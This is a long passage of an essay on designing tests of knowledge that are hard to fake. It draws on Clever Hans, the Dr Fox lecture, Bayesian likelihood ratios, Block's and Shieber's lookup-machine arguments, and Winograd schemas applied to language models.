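# Testing for real knowledge: how to design questions and tasks that are hard to fake

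## What these tests try to establish, and how people and machines pass without knowing

A test of knowledge is a question or task that examiners use to find out whether someone knows a subject. Schools, licensing boards, psychologists who study animals, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) all use such tests, and all face the same difficulty. The examiner sees only behaviour, and somebody who lacks the knowledge can still produce the right behaviour. A student may recite a proof she cannot follow. A job applicant may read answers off a second screen. A language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, may answer an exam question correctly because that text contained the answer.

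Knowledge here means a lasting ability to answer and act correctly across a subject, including on unfamiliar cases. Imitation means behaving like someone who has the knowledge without using that knowledge. A probe is a question or task meant to find out whether someone has a particular piece of knowledge. A false pass occurs when someone passes a probe without having the knowledge, and a false fail occurs when someone fails despite having it.

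Learning from others does not count as imitation in this sense. A chemist who got everything she knows from textbooks still knows chemistry. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro complains that critics apply a double standard when they treat training data as disqualifying a machine, although nobody treats schooling as disqualifying a human. He asks anyone who dismisses a pass as mimicry to name a criterion that would change their mind. The criterion must be testable and count equally for a human or an animal, and the critic must fix it before the results come in. This demand is fair, and it applies to examiners too, because someone who can explain away every possible pass is no longer testing anything.

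Testing on cases not met before can show whether a learner has merely copied what it saw. In an experiment by Loukola and colleagues that Gilestro recounts, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the observers later had a turn without the demonstrator, they rolled the nearest ball, even though the one they had seen moving was further away. A bee that had merely copied the movement would have chosen the far ball.

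### What a pass can support

At a minimum, a pass shows that the answer is right. An examiner usually also wants it to show that the ability is general, so that the test-taker will keep being right about other questions in the subject. Some people want to conclude further that the test-taker understands the subject as a human does, with the same concepts and the same kinds of mistakes. Each of these claims can easily be true without the next. For example, a machine could have a general ability that works very differently from a human's.

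Gilestro notes that when OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed the US bar exam, several critics accepted the score but denied that it was evidence of legal reasoning. They had a point about the exam. It samples a few hundred questions, and examiners trust the sample because people who can answer those questions can mostly do the related things that lawyers do. That may not hold for a machine, so somebody has to check. The same check is needed for a keystone set, a small set of questions that no human who misunderstands the concept would get entirely right.

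A thought experiment in *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the gap between right answers and general ability. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes the distance as half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. It gets only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Chen and colleagues say that whether LOOK-UP is the better physicist depends on whether performance *is* understanding or only evidence of it, and they leave the choice open. By the definition of knowledge used here, EQUATION is better despite its lower score, because it is still roughly right about times missing from the table, for which LOOK-UP has no answer.

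Passing a test can give good grounds for believing that a person or machine understands something, but it can't guarantee it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, which he likened to an oral examination, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him as claiming that a machine that can carry on such a conversation gives us good grounds for supposing it has intelligence of our kind, though people often attack the proposal as if he had offered a guarantee. How strong the grounds are depends greatly on the ways a faker could have passed.

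### Four routes to a false pass

The simplest way to pass without knowing is to memorise the answers. The candidate has seen the question before and stored the answer, as LOOK-UP does. With AI models, this usually happens through contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the model's training material. The developers may not know that the questions are there.

Surface cues are features of a question that let someone answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. If the longest option on a multiple-choice test tends to be the correct one, a candidate who notices this can use test-taking skill to score well in a subject they have never studied.

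Fluent bluffers imitate the confidence, vocabulary and manner of an expert, and an examiner who judges by impression assumes they have the knowledge too. This doesn't work when a question has one answer that the examiner can check.

Outside help means answers that another person, a search engine or an AI system supplies during the test. The answers may come from real knowledge that the examiner credits to the wrong party. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained AI system on its own from the same system with access to tools or a human guide, and from the whole ensemble. An ensemble can understand something that none of its members understands. A student and a chatbot may therefore know organic chemistry as a pair, and the examiner's only mistake is to credit the student alone.

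### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed visitors a horse called Hans that tapped out answers with its forefoot. Hans seemed to do sums, read, spell, name the day of the week for a given date and pick out the wrong note in a chord. Many sceptics were persuaded when Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was absent. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for tricks and found none. They thought they could also rule out unintentional signals, at least of the kinds then known. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then conducted a longer investigation, in which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

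In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) began by keeping the answer from everybody who might pass it on, showing the horse Hans number cards that nobody present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. In one run, Pfungst showed the same card under both conditions. For an 8, Hans tapped fourteen times when the questioner didn't know the number and then eight times when he did. For a 4, Hans tapped eight times and then four.

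Pfungst tested Hans's addition with problems whose answers no human knew. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right.

The calendar test shows how easily such a precaution can fail. Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and happened to know the weekdays of exactly those four. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, neither the keeper nor the horse could name the weekday.

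So Hans needed help from someone who knew the answer. Von Osten believed the horse could hear a questioner's silent inner speech. In 20 tests with the sound supposedly blocked, by ear-muffs for instance, 95% of the answers were wrong, and in 28 tests with the sound supposedly free to pass, every answer was right. When Pfungst repeated both kinds of test, he got correct answers in conditions where, according to the theory, there should have been none. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected the horse to fail when the sound was blocked and succeed when it wasn't, and the horse was responding to him.

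Next Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders fifteen centimetres square and had the questioner stand to one side, where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans strained to look round, so Pfungst sorted the 102 tests by whether the horse had managed to see the questioner.

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 56 | 89% |
| Undecided | 11 | 18% |
| No | 35 | 6% |

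Earlier blinder tests had misled people. Von Osten's blinders were too small and stuck out from the head, so Hans could often see around them. When Pfungst used these blinders, he couldn't decide in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those tests right. Von Osten had been counting such cases as "not seen". If Pfungst's results were counted the same way, Hans would appear to be right about half the time without seeing anyone. A Berlin newspaper did report that Hans could answer in blinders.

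Pfungst still had to find the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Observers with stopwatches found that the jerk generally came before Hans drew his foot back, though the timings were messy for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. The decisive evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until 14, and got 14. Hans would also start tapping without being asked anything if Pfungst stooped to write a note.

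This fits better as a surface cue than as outside help, because nobody was trying to help and the signal was part of how the question reached the horse. One could still argue for outside help, since the answer came from another person. The commission had looked for cheating and correctly concluded that the man was honest.

### The Dr Fox lecture

Hans gave exact answers that anyone could check, but bluffing works best where nobody checks. The best-known demonstration is a lecture given to a small group of American university teachers in 1970, during a course about teaching in the health professions. Strømsø (2016) describes it in *Forførende entusiasme*, a review of forty years of research on the episode. The organisers introduced the speaker as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, but he was a professional actor. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly,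 who published the study in 1973, had rewritten a popular article on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to fill it with ambiguities, invented terms, false inferences and contradictions. The actor delivered this for an hour with lively gestures and jokes.

The audience then discussed the lecture with him for half an hour before filling in a questionnaire. Their responses were uniformly positive, so their questions had not exposed him. Two more groups, who saw the lecture on film and could not question him, also liked it. More than 90% of the 55 people in the three audiences said that the lecture had stimulated their thinking. *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) describes them as psychiatrists, psychologists, social work educators and educational administrators, nine of whom reported having read Dr Fox's publications.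 Game theory was outside their professions. A discussion period exposes a bluffer only if someone in the room can tell a good answer from a bad one and is willing to press the speaker.

The study is weaker than its fame suggests. It had no control group. Its yes-or-no questions favoured the speaker, because some people tend to agree with whatever is on a form, and the grand introduction may also have raised his ratings. The form's items included whether he seemed interested in his subject and whether he presented it in an interesting way. An actor can honestly earn a yes to both, so high marks for a lively talk are not quite a false pass in game theory.

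In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to university students and corrected several of these faults. In some groups they dropped the introduction or warned the students against automatic agreement, but the ratings stayed high. They also asked whether the students had learned anything, and concluded from the answers that the lecture had not seduced its audience into an illusion of learning. That conclusion is too strong. Kurtz reports that almost all the students felt they had learned nothing, but Strømsø looked more closely at the results and found that about 30% thought they had learned something from a talk with no content. Students who had already studied game theory called the content meaningless in conversation, yet still found Dr Fox engaging.

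Strømsø also covers a run of controlled experiments from the 1970s, in which the same actor gave medical lectures with varying amounts of real content, in either a lively or a flat style. Overall ratings of the lively version hardly depended on how much content it had. Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data in 1982, splitting the overall rating into its parts, and found that liveliness affected how enthusiastic students thought the lecturer was, while content affected how knowledgeable they thought he was. Students who had been promised money for a good score on a later test responded only to content, while liveliness swayed those who had not. These results suggest that bluffing works best when the judge has a vague question to answer and nothing at stake.

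### Why failure can mislead as well

Since the linguist Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s, researchers on language and mind have distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone produces on a given occasion. A probe measures performance, but the examiner wants to measure competence. The false passes above are cases of performance without competence. Someone can just as easily have the competence and fail. A candidate who knows the law may freeze in front of three professors. Another may read a badly worded question in a way the examiner didn't intend, and answer that version correctly. Someone who can do long division on paper may fail because the test uses an on-screen format they have never seen.

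Test formats that suit the examiner can miss whole kinds of ability. Gilestro observes that fish look unintelligent on tasks modelled on human skills, though they may have spatial and electromagnetic senses that those tasks don't test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. However intelligent it was, it would fail Turing's game as soon as it was asked "Are you a machine?"

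Pfungst had to deal with the same worry. Hans raved and tore at the lines when anyone tried to tie him during the blinder tests, so fright might have kept him from doing arithmetic. But he wore the same blinders when the questioner was in view, and then he got 89% of the answers right. Fright therefore doesn't explain why he failed when he couldn't see the questioner. An examiner who suspects that nerves or an awkward format caused a failure can likewise keep that burden the same in both conditions and change only the suspected cue.

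### How much a pass is worth

Since knowers sometimes fail and non-knowers sometimes pass, a result only shifts the odds. The size of the shift is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the person knows than if they do not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, then takes one line:

odds of knowledge after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

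Suppose an examiner thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of knowing the subject, and people who know it pass the test 95% of the time. If people who don't know it pass 40% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95/40, or about 2.4, and raises the probability of knowledge to about 70%. A pass is then weak evidence, even though people who know the subject rarely fail. If people who don't know it pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 95%.

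| Knowers who pass | Non-knowers who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of knowledge after a pass | After a fail | After a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% | 30% | 57% |

In the bottom row, 40% of test-takers who know the subject fail because of nerves or a strange format. A pass is still strong evidence of knowledge, but a fail is now weak evidence of ignorance, since nearly a third of those who fail know the subject. The last column shows that when few test-takers know the subject, even a good test leaves plenty of room for doubt.

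The same arithmetic applies to Hans. Assume that a horse able to read numerals would tap the right number 95% of the time. Hans, who could only read the questioner, got 98% right when the questioner knew the number. A correct answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was no evidence of reading, however many spectators saw it. When the questioner didn't know the number, Hans got 8% right, so each correct answer would have had a likelihood ratio of about 12. The horse and the card were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the lower false-pass rate.

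The false-pass rate also depends on who is doing the faking. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question passes a quarter of the time, while someone who has seen the answer key passes every time. How hard a probe is to fake should therefore be judged by its false-pass rate against the best available imitator, not an average ignorant person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, could seem intelligent to ordinary observers for long stretches, but that Turing's game requires a machine to survive an interrogator who knows that one of the two players is a machine. However, the examiner has to guess what the best imitator can do. The commission of 1904 had a circus manager to rule out every signal known to horse trainers, but Hans was using one that none of them knew.

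## Why nobody can memorise answers to every possible question

An examiner can rule out a machine that imitates knowledge by storing an answer to everything anyone might ask, without having to guess what tricks it uses. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what such a machine would prove, and a later calculation shows that a physically possible one could keep up a conversation only briefly.

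### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without thinking. Its programmers imagine every sentence a questioner might open with and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the questioner could say next, and continue until the conversations last an hour. To keep the character consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine only has to find the conversation so far in this enormous tree of possible conversations and type the reply stored there.

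Such a machine would pass Turing's game for an hour however clever the questions were, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation when only one of them is intelligent. Block would still call Martians intelligent if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He excludes only certain ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking it up.

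Block's machine is awkward for a definition of knowledge as the ability to answer correctly on unfamiliar cases, because no case is unfamiliar to it during the hour. Unlike the LOOK-UP table for falling objects, its table has no gaps, so if the machine could exist, no question asked within the hour would expose it. The table does run out when the hour ends, but Block replies that people have limits too, and that few could get through a test lasting ninety years.

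Block knew that the table would be absurdly large. He guessed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test needs about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. The size didn't trouble him, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and one logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim.

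### How quickly the storage runs out

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks how long a real one could keep up a conversation. His first estimate was less than a minute. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) refined the calculation, which needs only three quantities.

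The first is the rate at which a questioner produces unpredictable material. English is partly predictable, so Shieber allows only five bits per word, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. At 200 words a minute, this is about 16.7 bits per second, which he calls β. Somebody who talks for t seconds produces βt bits and could have said any of about 2^(βt) things. Each extra second multiplies that number by roughly 100,000.

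The machine needs an entry for every one of these possibilities, and an entry takes up at least one bit. Suppose the store is a sphere of radius r, and let α be the number of bits that fit in a sphere of radius 1. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the store holds αr³ bits, and the machine can cope only as long as

2^(βt) ≤ αr³

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides and dividing by β gives the longest conversation it can handle:

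t = log₂(αr³) / β

Shieber begins with a store the size of the universe. He takes r to be about 2.2 × 10^17 light-seconds, the distance light travels in half the age of the universe. He puts one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, because packing information more tightly would take enough energy to create a black hole. That makes α about 4.8 × 10^131, and the whole store holds about 4.9 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is 610, which divided by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds.

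A store that size would be useless in practice, since an answer from the far edge would take billions of years to arrive. If answers have to arrive before the conversation ends, the radius can't exceed t light-seconds. Putting r = 36.6 into the formula gives 27.2 seconds, putting in 27.2 gives 27.1, and further repetition doesn't change the result. If the question also has to travel out to the edge, the figure is 26.9. The result now depends only on the density of storage, the speed of light and the rate of speech, and no longer on the size of the universe.

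| Store | Density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal delays | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Largest store whose signals arrive in time | One bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| Sphere one mile in radius | A trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

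These seconds count only the time the questioner spends talking. The machine stores only one reply to each thing the questioner might say, so its replies don't increase the number of entries. A conversation in which both sides talk equally could therefore last about twice as long.

Even large changes in the inputs barely affect the answer, because it depends on their logarithms. Shieber inverted the Planck length conversion, which made α about eighteen times too large, but correcting the error takes only a quarter of a second off the 36.6 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds. Block's own guess of 10^15 possibilities per sentence gives a similar result, since the universe would be full by the thirteenth sentence.

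Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let the tapes fit inside a head. Shieber answers with the holographic principle, a result from the physics of gravity. It says that a region's surface area limits how much information the region can hold, however finely matter divides. By this limit, even the universe-sized store could cover only about 25 seconds of conversation.

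None of this refutes Block's argument about how to define intelligence, because a definition would have to hold even if the laws of physics were different, as Shieber concedes. But an examiner wants to know about candidates that exist, and a physically impossible imitator adds nothing to the false-pass rate.

Block and Shieber still disagree about what behaviour can reveal. Block considered amending the definition to exclude machines whose resources grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He objected that this would concede his point, because it sets a condition on the machine's internal workings. Shieber agrees that it does, but replies that a long enough conversation tests whether the machine meets that condition.

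### From a few questions to all of them

The table has to be huge because it covers every possible question, but an examiner asks only a few, and a machine that had stored only those answers would need very little memory. Shieber answers this objection by comparing Turing's game to an interactive proof, a procedure in which random questioning makes a false pass improbable but not impossible.

His example concerns two large networks of dots joined by lines. A prover claims that the networks are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The networks are too big for the examiner to check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its dots and asks which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a prover who can tell them apart will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy could have come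 from either, and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round half the time and passes k rounds with probability 1 in 2^k, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds.

Computer scientists judge such procedures by two properties. A procedure is complete if a prover whose claim is true passes with high probability, so false fails are rare. It is sound if a prover whose claim is false has only a small probability of passing, whatever strategy they use, so false passes are rare. In the network example, an honest prover always passes, so passing twenty rounds has a likelihood ratio of about a million. The condition "whatever strategy they use" matters most to an examiner, because it lets her calculate the best imitator's chance of passing without having to imagine how they would do it.

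Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. Suppose someone has a general ability if they would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. The examiner tries k lines at random and passes anyone who responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The chance that someone without the ability passes is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. People who respond sensibly 99% of the time will almost never fail. The exact thresholds matter little as long as there is a gap between those who have the ability and those who lack it.

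A machine that passes can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, including those nobody tried. Storing half of them instead of all halves the space needed, but making the conversation 0.06 seconds longer doubles it again, so the storage limit still applies.

Only the person who chose the questions can rely on the guarantee. In what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive to an onlooker, who can't tell that the questions were restricted. Likewise, in the network example, anyone who knew how the coin had landed could produce a perfect record without knowing anything about networks.

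Random questions don't protect against outside help either. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. He copies the first one's moves in his game against the second, and the second one's replies in his game against the first. Each grandmaster thinks Jones is brilliant. A limit on storage would not expose him, because he only relays moves and doesn't need to store any.

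### A book that adds and a book that can't exist

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who replies to Chinese messages by following a book, and argued that the man would not know Chinese even if he memorised the book. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque replies that this depends on the book. He moves the argument to arithmetic because it is hard to say what a rule for conversation would look like.

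He imagines a person who can't add. Visitors hand this person a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and ask for the total. The person can give the correct total without adding by looking it up in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number tells the person which chapter to turn to, the second which section, and so on until they reach the printed answer.

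But Book A needs 10^200 entries, even though each question fits easily on one page. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^100, well above the usual estimate of around 10^80. Even with that many atoms, each would have to hold 10^100 entries. A shorter edition wouldn't help, because if it held 10^20 answers, about the most he thought anyone could store, the chance that a random sheet appeared in it would be 1 in 10^180.

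Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working down the rightmost column, writing the last digit of the total and carrying the rest to the next column. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. That seems right, because schools teach addition in much the same way, and the method works on problems nobody has seen before.

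Levesque then asks whether a third book might produce the sums in a more roundabout way. It could contain a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which the reader would use to work through the list two numbers at a time. But after the first step the running total may have eleven digits, which the table doesn't cover. The reader would need a rule for carrying, and would then be close to doing addition. The example is convincing for arithmetic, but it applies to Chinese only by analogy, because nobody can write out the rules of conversation in a pamphlet and inspect them.

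### Where the table's answers would come from

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, also stresses the size of Block's table, calculating that a single turn of up to 500 characters allows more than 10^367 possible inputs. But he supposes for the sake of argument that the table exists, and asks who filled it in.

If people prepared the memorised answers, the judge is talking to those people through a recording. McDermott imagines a crowd of actors who prepare replies one exchange ahead of the judge, then two, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour of conversation in advance. Everyone would say the actors were cheating when they worked one exchange ahead, and he sees no point at which preparing further ahead makes it fair.

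The table could also come from a program. Suppose a program can think as Aunt Bertha does, which McDermott takes to be an open possibility. It reads a question, works out a reply and updates its memory. A programmer could replace the first step with a separate branch for each possible question, compute the reply and updated memory for every branch in advance, and then do the same for the next question. Software that speeds up other programs makes similar changes on a small scale. After enough rounds, the program becomes a list of the form "if the questions so far were these, print this", which is Block's table. The program's behaviour never changed, and McDermott can find no step at which it stopped being intelligent. He concludes that we can't simply assume the table is mindless.

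The argument is weaker than it looks. A long series of small changes can take something away even if no single step does, just as losing one hair at a time can leave a person bald. McDermott calls the changes mindless, but computing a reply in advance means running the program's reasoning on that question. It is at least as natural to say that the thinking happened while the table was being built, and that the table is a record of it. McDermott is still right that a complete table of good answers has to come from something that could work them out, barring the cosmic accident that Block allows for.

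### Predictable questions and compact rules

Shieber's limit depends on a questioner who produces nearly 17 unpredictable bits every second. Most exams produce far fewer. Suppose an exam draws ten questions from a published bank of 10,000. There are about 10^40 possible exams, but a candidate has to memorise only 10,000 answers, because no answer depends on the other questions. Each question carries about 13 bits, however long it takes to read aloud. Pruss (2024) suggests limiting a machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of human capacity. That would exclude Block's machine, but not one that stores 10,000 answers. An AI model whose training material included the bank could easily store that many.

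The number of entries explodes only when the right answer depends on many things at once, as with Levesque's list of numbers or a conversation in which each question builds on the last. Even then, the candidate may be able to make the questions more predictable. McDermott describes the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. Its interviews usually lasted five minutes, far beyond Shieber's limit, yet entrants tried to get by with small scripts. They invented eccentric characters, asked the judges about themselves and printed long prepared speeches to use up the time. The organisers helped by asking the judges not to probe too sharply.

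Block thought that a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with such tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose the thread. McDermott replies that the program would have to rely almost entirely on the tricks. For example, a questioner might say that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate copy of everything that follows for each possible name, while a program that stores the name in a labelled slot needs only one. The slot is a small rule that works even for names the programmer never thought of. Shrinking the table to a feasible size would take an enormous number of such rules, and at some point those rules amount to an ability to converse.

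The formula also applies to a language model. A model with a trillion adjustable 16-bit numbers holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If it used all of them to store replies, it could cover about 2.6 seconds of unpredictable talk, or just under nine words. A model that keeps giving sensible answers in a long and open conversation must therefore be doing something more compact than looking up complete replies, though we can't tell from the calculation what that is. The model may have compressed its training material into rules quite unlike a human's, which may fail where a human's would not.

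Random questions may miss such failures too. A copy of Book B might contain one extra, mistaken instruction that applies only when a column adds up to more than 170. Columns of twenty random digits, including the carried amount, add up to about 100 on average and almost never exceed 170. Somebody using this book would pass thousands of random tests and then fail on a sheet that lists 9,999,999,999 twenty times. To find the mistake, the examiner has to suspect that large totals cause errors and test them on purpose.

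## Tasks once thought impossible to pass without understanding

An examiner can look for a task that only someone with the knowledge could do, rather than hope that random questions will hit a weak spot. Arguments for such tasks have two premises: that the task requires a certain kind of knowledge, and that machines lack it. Machines have since done well on four of the best-known tasks of this kind. When a machine passes one, the task didn't require the knowledge, the machine had acquired it, or both.

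### Rating invented words

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) proposed questions that only someone who had lived a human life could answer as humans do. People would rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. They would also rate dry leaves as hiding places and purses as weapons. The interrogator puts fifty to a hundred such questions to a sample of people, and then to the two candidates in Turing's game. She concludes that the human is the candidate whose ratings are closer to the sample's averages.

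Robert French proposed testing machines with questions about invented words, which they can't look up. People dislike "Flugblogs" as a cereal name because it reminds them of "ugh", "thug" and "blob", while "Flugly" reminds them of "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. They pick up these associations over a lifetime, mostly without noticing, so French called the questions subcognitive. A programmer could poll people and store their ratings, but a tester could always invent more words. French concluded that to pass, a machine would have to experience the world as humans do, such as by falling off bicycles and smelling sewage.

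French agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he complained that intelligent machines would fail. He imagined islanders whose only flying animals are seagulls, and who certify that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail. He repeated this complaint in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), calling the test too hard for any machine that wasn't a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human.

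Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a program that had no body and only counted words on web pages. It measured how strongly a word goes with another by a simple ratio:

score = pages where the two words occur close together ÷ pages containing the second word

Turney had designed the program to find synonyms. It correctly chose "imposed" as the synonym for "levied" because "levied" occurred near "imposed" on about 0.2% of the pages containing "imposed", more than fifty times the equivalent rate for "believed". The program got 74% of 80 such questions right on a test of English for foreign students, while applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5%.

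For "Flugly", he had the program search for any word beginning with "Flu" near "actress" on pages that also contained "glamorous", near "accountant" on pages with "movie", and near "bear" on pages with "teddy". He then rescaled the three scores to a range of 1 to 10.

| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a match | Pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
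| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French had ranked the three in the same order. The program also gave sensible ratings to banana peels (1), radios (4) and coconut shells (10) as musical instruments.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Turney's scale always gives the lowest item a 1 and the highest a 10, so with three items the program could go wrong only in their order and in the middle rating. A random order would be right one time in six. The only match for the actress was on a page about a milk advertising campaign, where the word "Fluid" appeared. When Turney asked about smells, the program found nothing about a wet bath towel or a hospital corridor, so it gave each the default middle rating of 5. He checked the ratings only with an informal survey.

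In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001), French and Labiouse tried the program on new questions, and it did badly. Twenty-six students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, but the program gave slimeballs and bastards its lowest ratings. It also rated twenty first names as names for a father and then as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings were almost identical (correlation 0.99), and John came top in both. "Father" and "mother" tend to occur in the same texts, and the program had no way to use the fact that fathers are men.

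French and Labiouse add that a better program wouldn't have helped, because a clever interrogator could try her questions on it beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. This is a good way to unmask a particular program but a poor way to measure knowledge, since an examiner who throws out every question a candidate can answer will make any candidate look ignorant.

So French was right about Turney's program, but he was too pessimistic about what a machine could learn from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked language models to judge how similar pairs of things such as colours, musical pitches or tastes were, using only written descriptions. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six modalities. Researchers also still use French's ideas as tests. In *Turing-like tests for language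 and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including word association. They describe the gap as narrowing, not closed. These systems learn from text written by people with bodies, and much of what those people learned through their bodies evidently got into the writing.

### One changed word

Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, gives this example of a Winograd schema. A tree crashed through the speaker's roof in a storm, and now the speaker has to get it removed. "It" refers to the tree, but would refer to the roof if "removed" were changed to "repaired". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know that people clear away fallen trees and mend damaged roofs.

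The computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair of this kind in 1972. In 2011 Hector Levesque, who wrote about the book of sums, proposed a test made up of such pairs as an alternative to Turing's game. A machine wouldn't have to pretend to be human, and examiners could mark its answers right or wrong.

Levesque knew that a machine could pass a badly written pair with a simple trick. One of his bad examples says that some women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, or because they were carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. He also rejected a pair in which a racing car passes a school bus because it is going so fast or so slow, since "fast" is already associated with racing cars. He wanted questions that people would find easy but that nobody could answer by counting words in a large collection of text.

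The example of the tree and the roof doesn't meet this standard. Ananya points out that a language model's training text will mention roofs being repaired far more often than trees. A program that used only this frequency, and the equivalent one for removal, would get both versions right. Such frequencies are a poor substitute for common sense in unusual cases, even if one could argue that knowing what people repair is exactly the common sense the test was after. For example, if the tree were a piece of stage scenery that had broken against a concrete roof, the tree would be what needed repairing.

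Programs did badly at first. In a 2016 contest, the best entry got 58% of the pronoun questions right and needed 90% to advance. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, had more success by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and using a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. This method got about 64% of Levesque's collection right without anyone programming in facts about the world. By 2019, researchers had given larger models extra training on tens of thousands of similar sentences, and the best scored about 90%.

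Researchers then looked for surface cues in the sentences. Ananya describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense, then gave them to a model called RoBERTa. People could only guess at the answers, which would get half of them right. RoBERTa got at least 60% right, compared with more than 80% in some tests on intact sentences.

We can roughly estimate how much of the score the cues could explain if we assume that the model either works out an answer or guesses, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. To get 60% of the nonsense sentences right, it must have worked out about 20% of them from cues. To get 80% of the intact sentences right, it must have worked out about 60%. Cues that survive in nonsense would then explain about a third of the answers it worked out for the intact sentences. The true share could be higher, because making a sentence nonsensical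 may also destroy cues.

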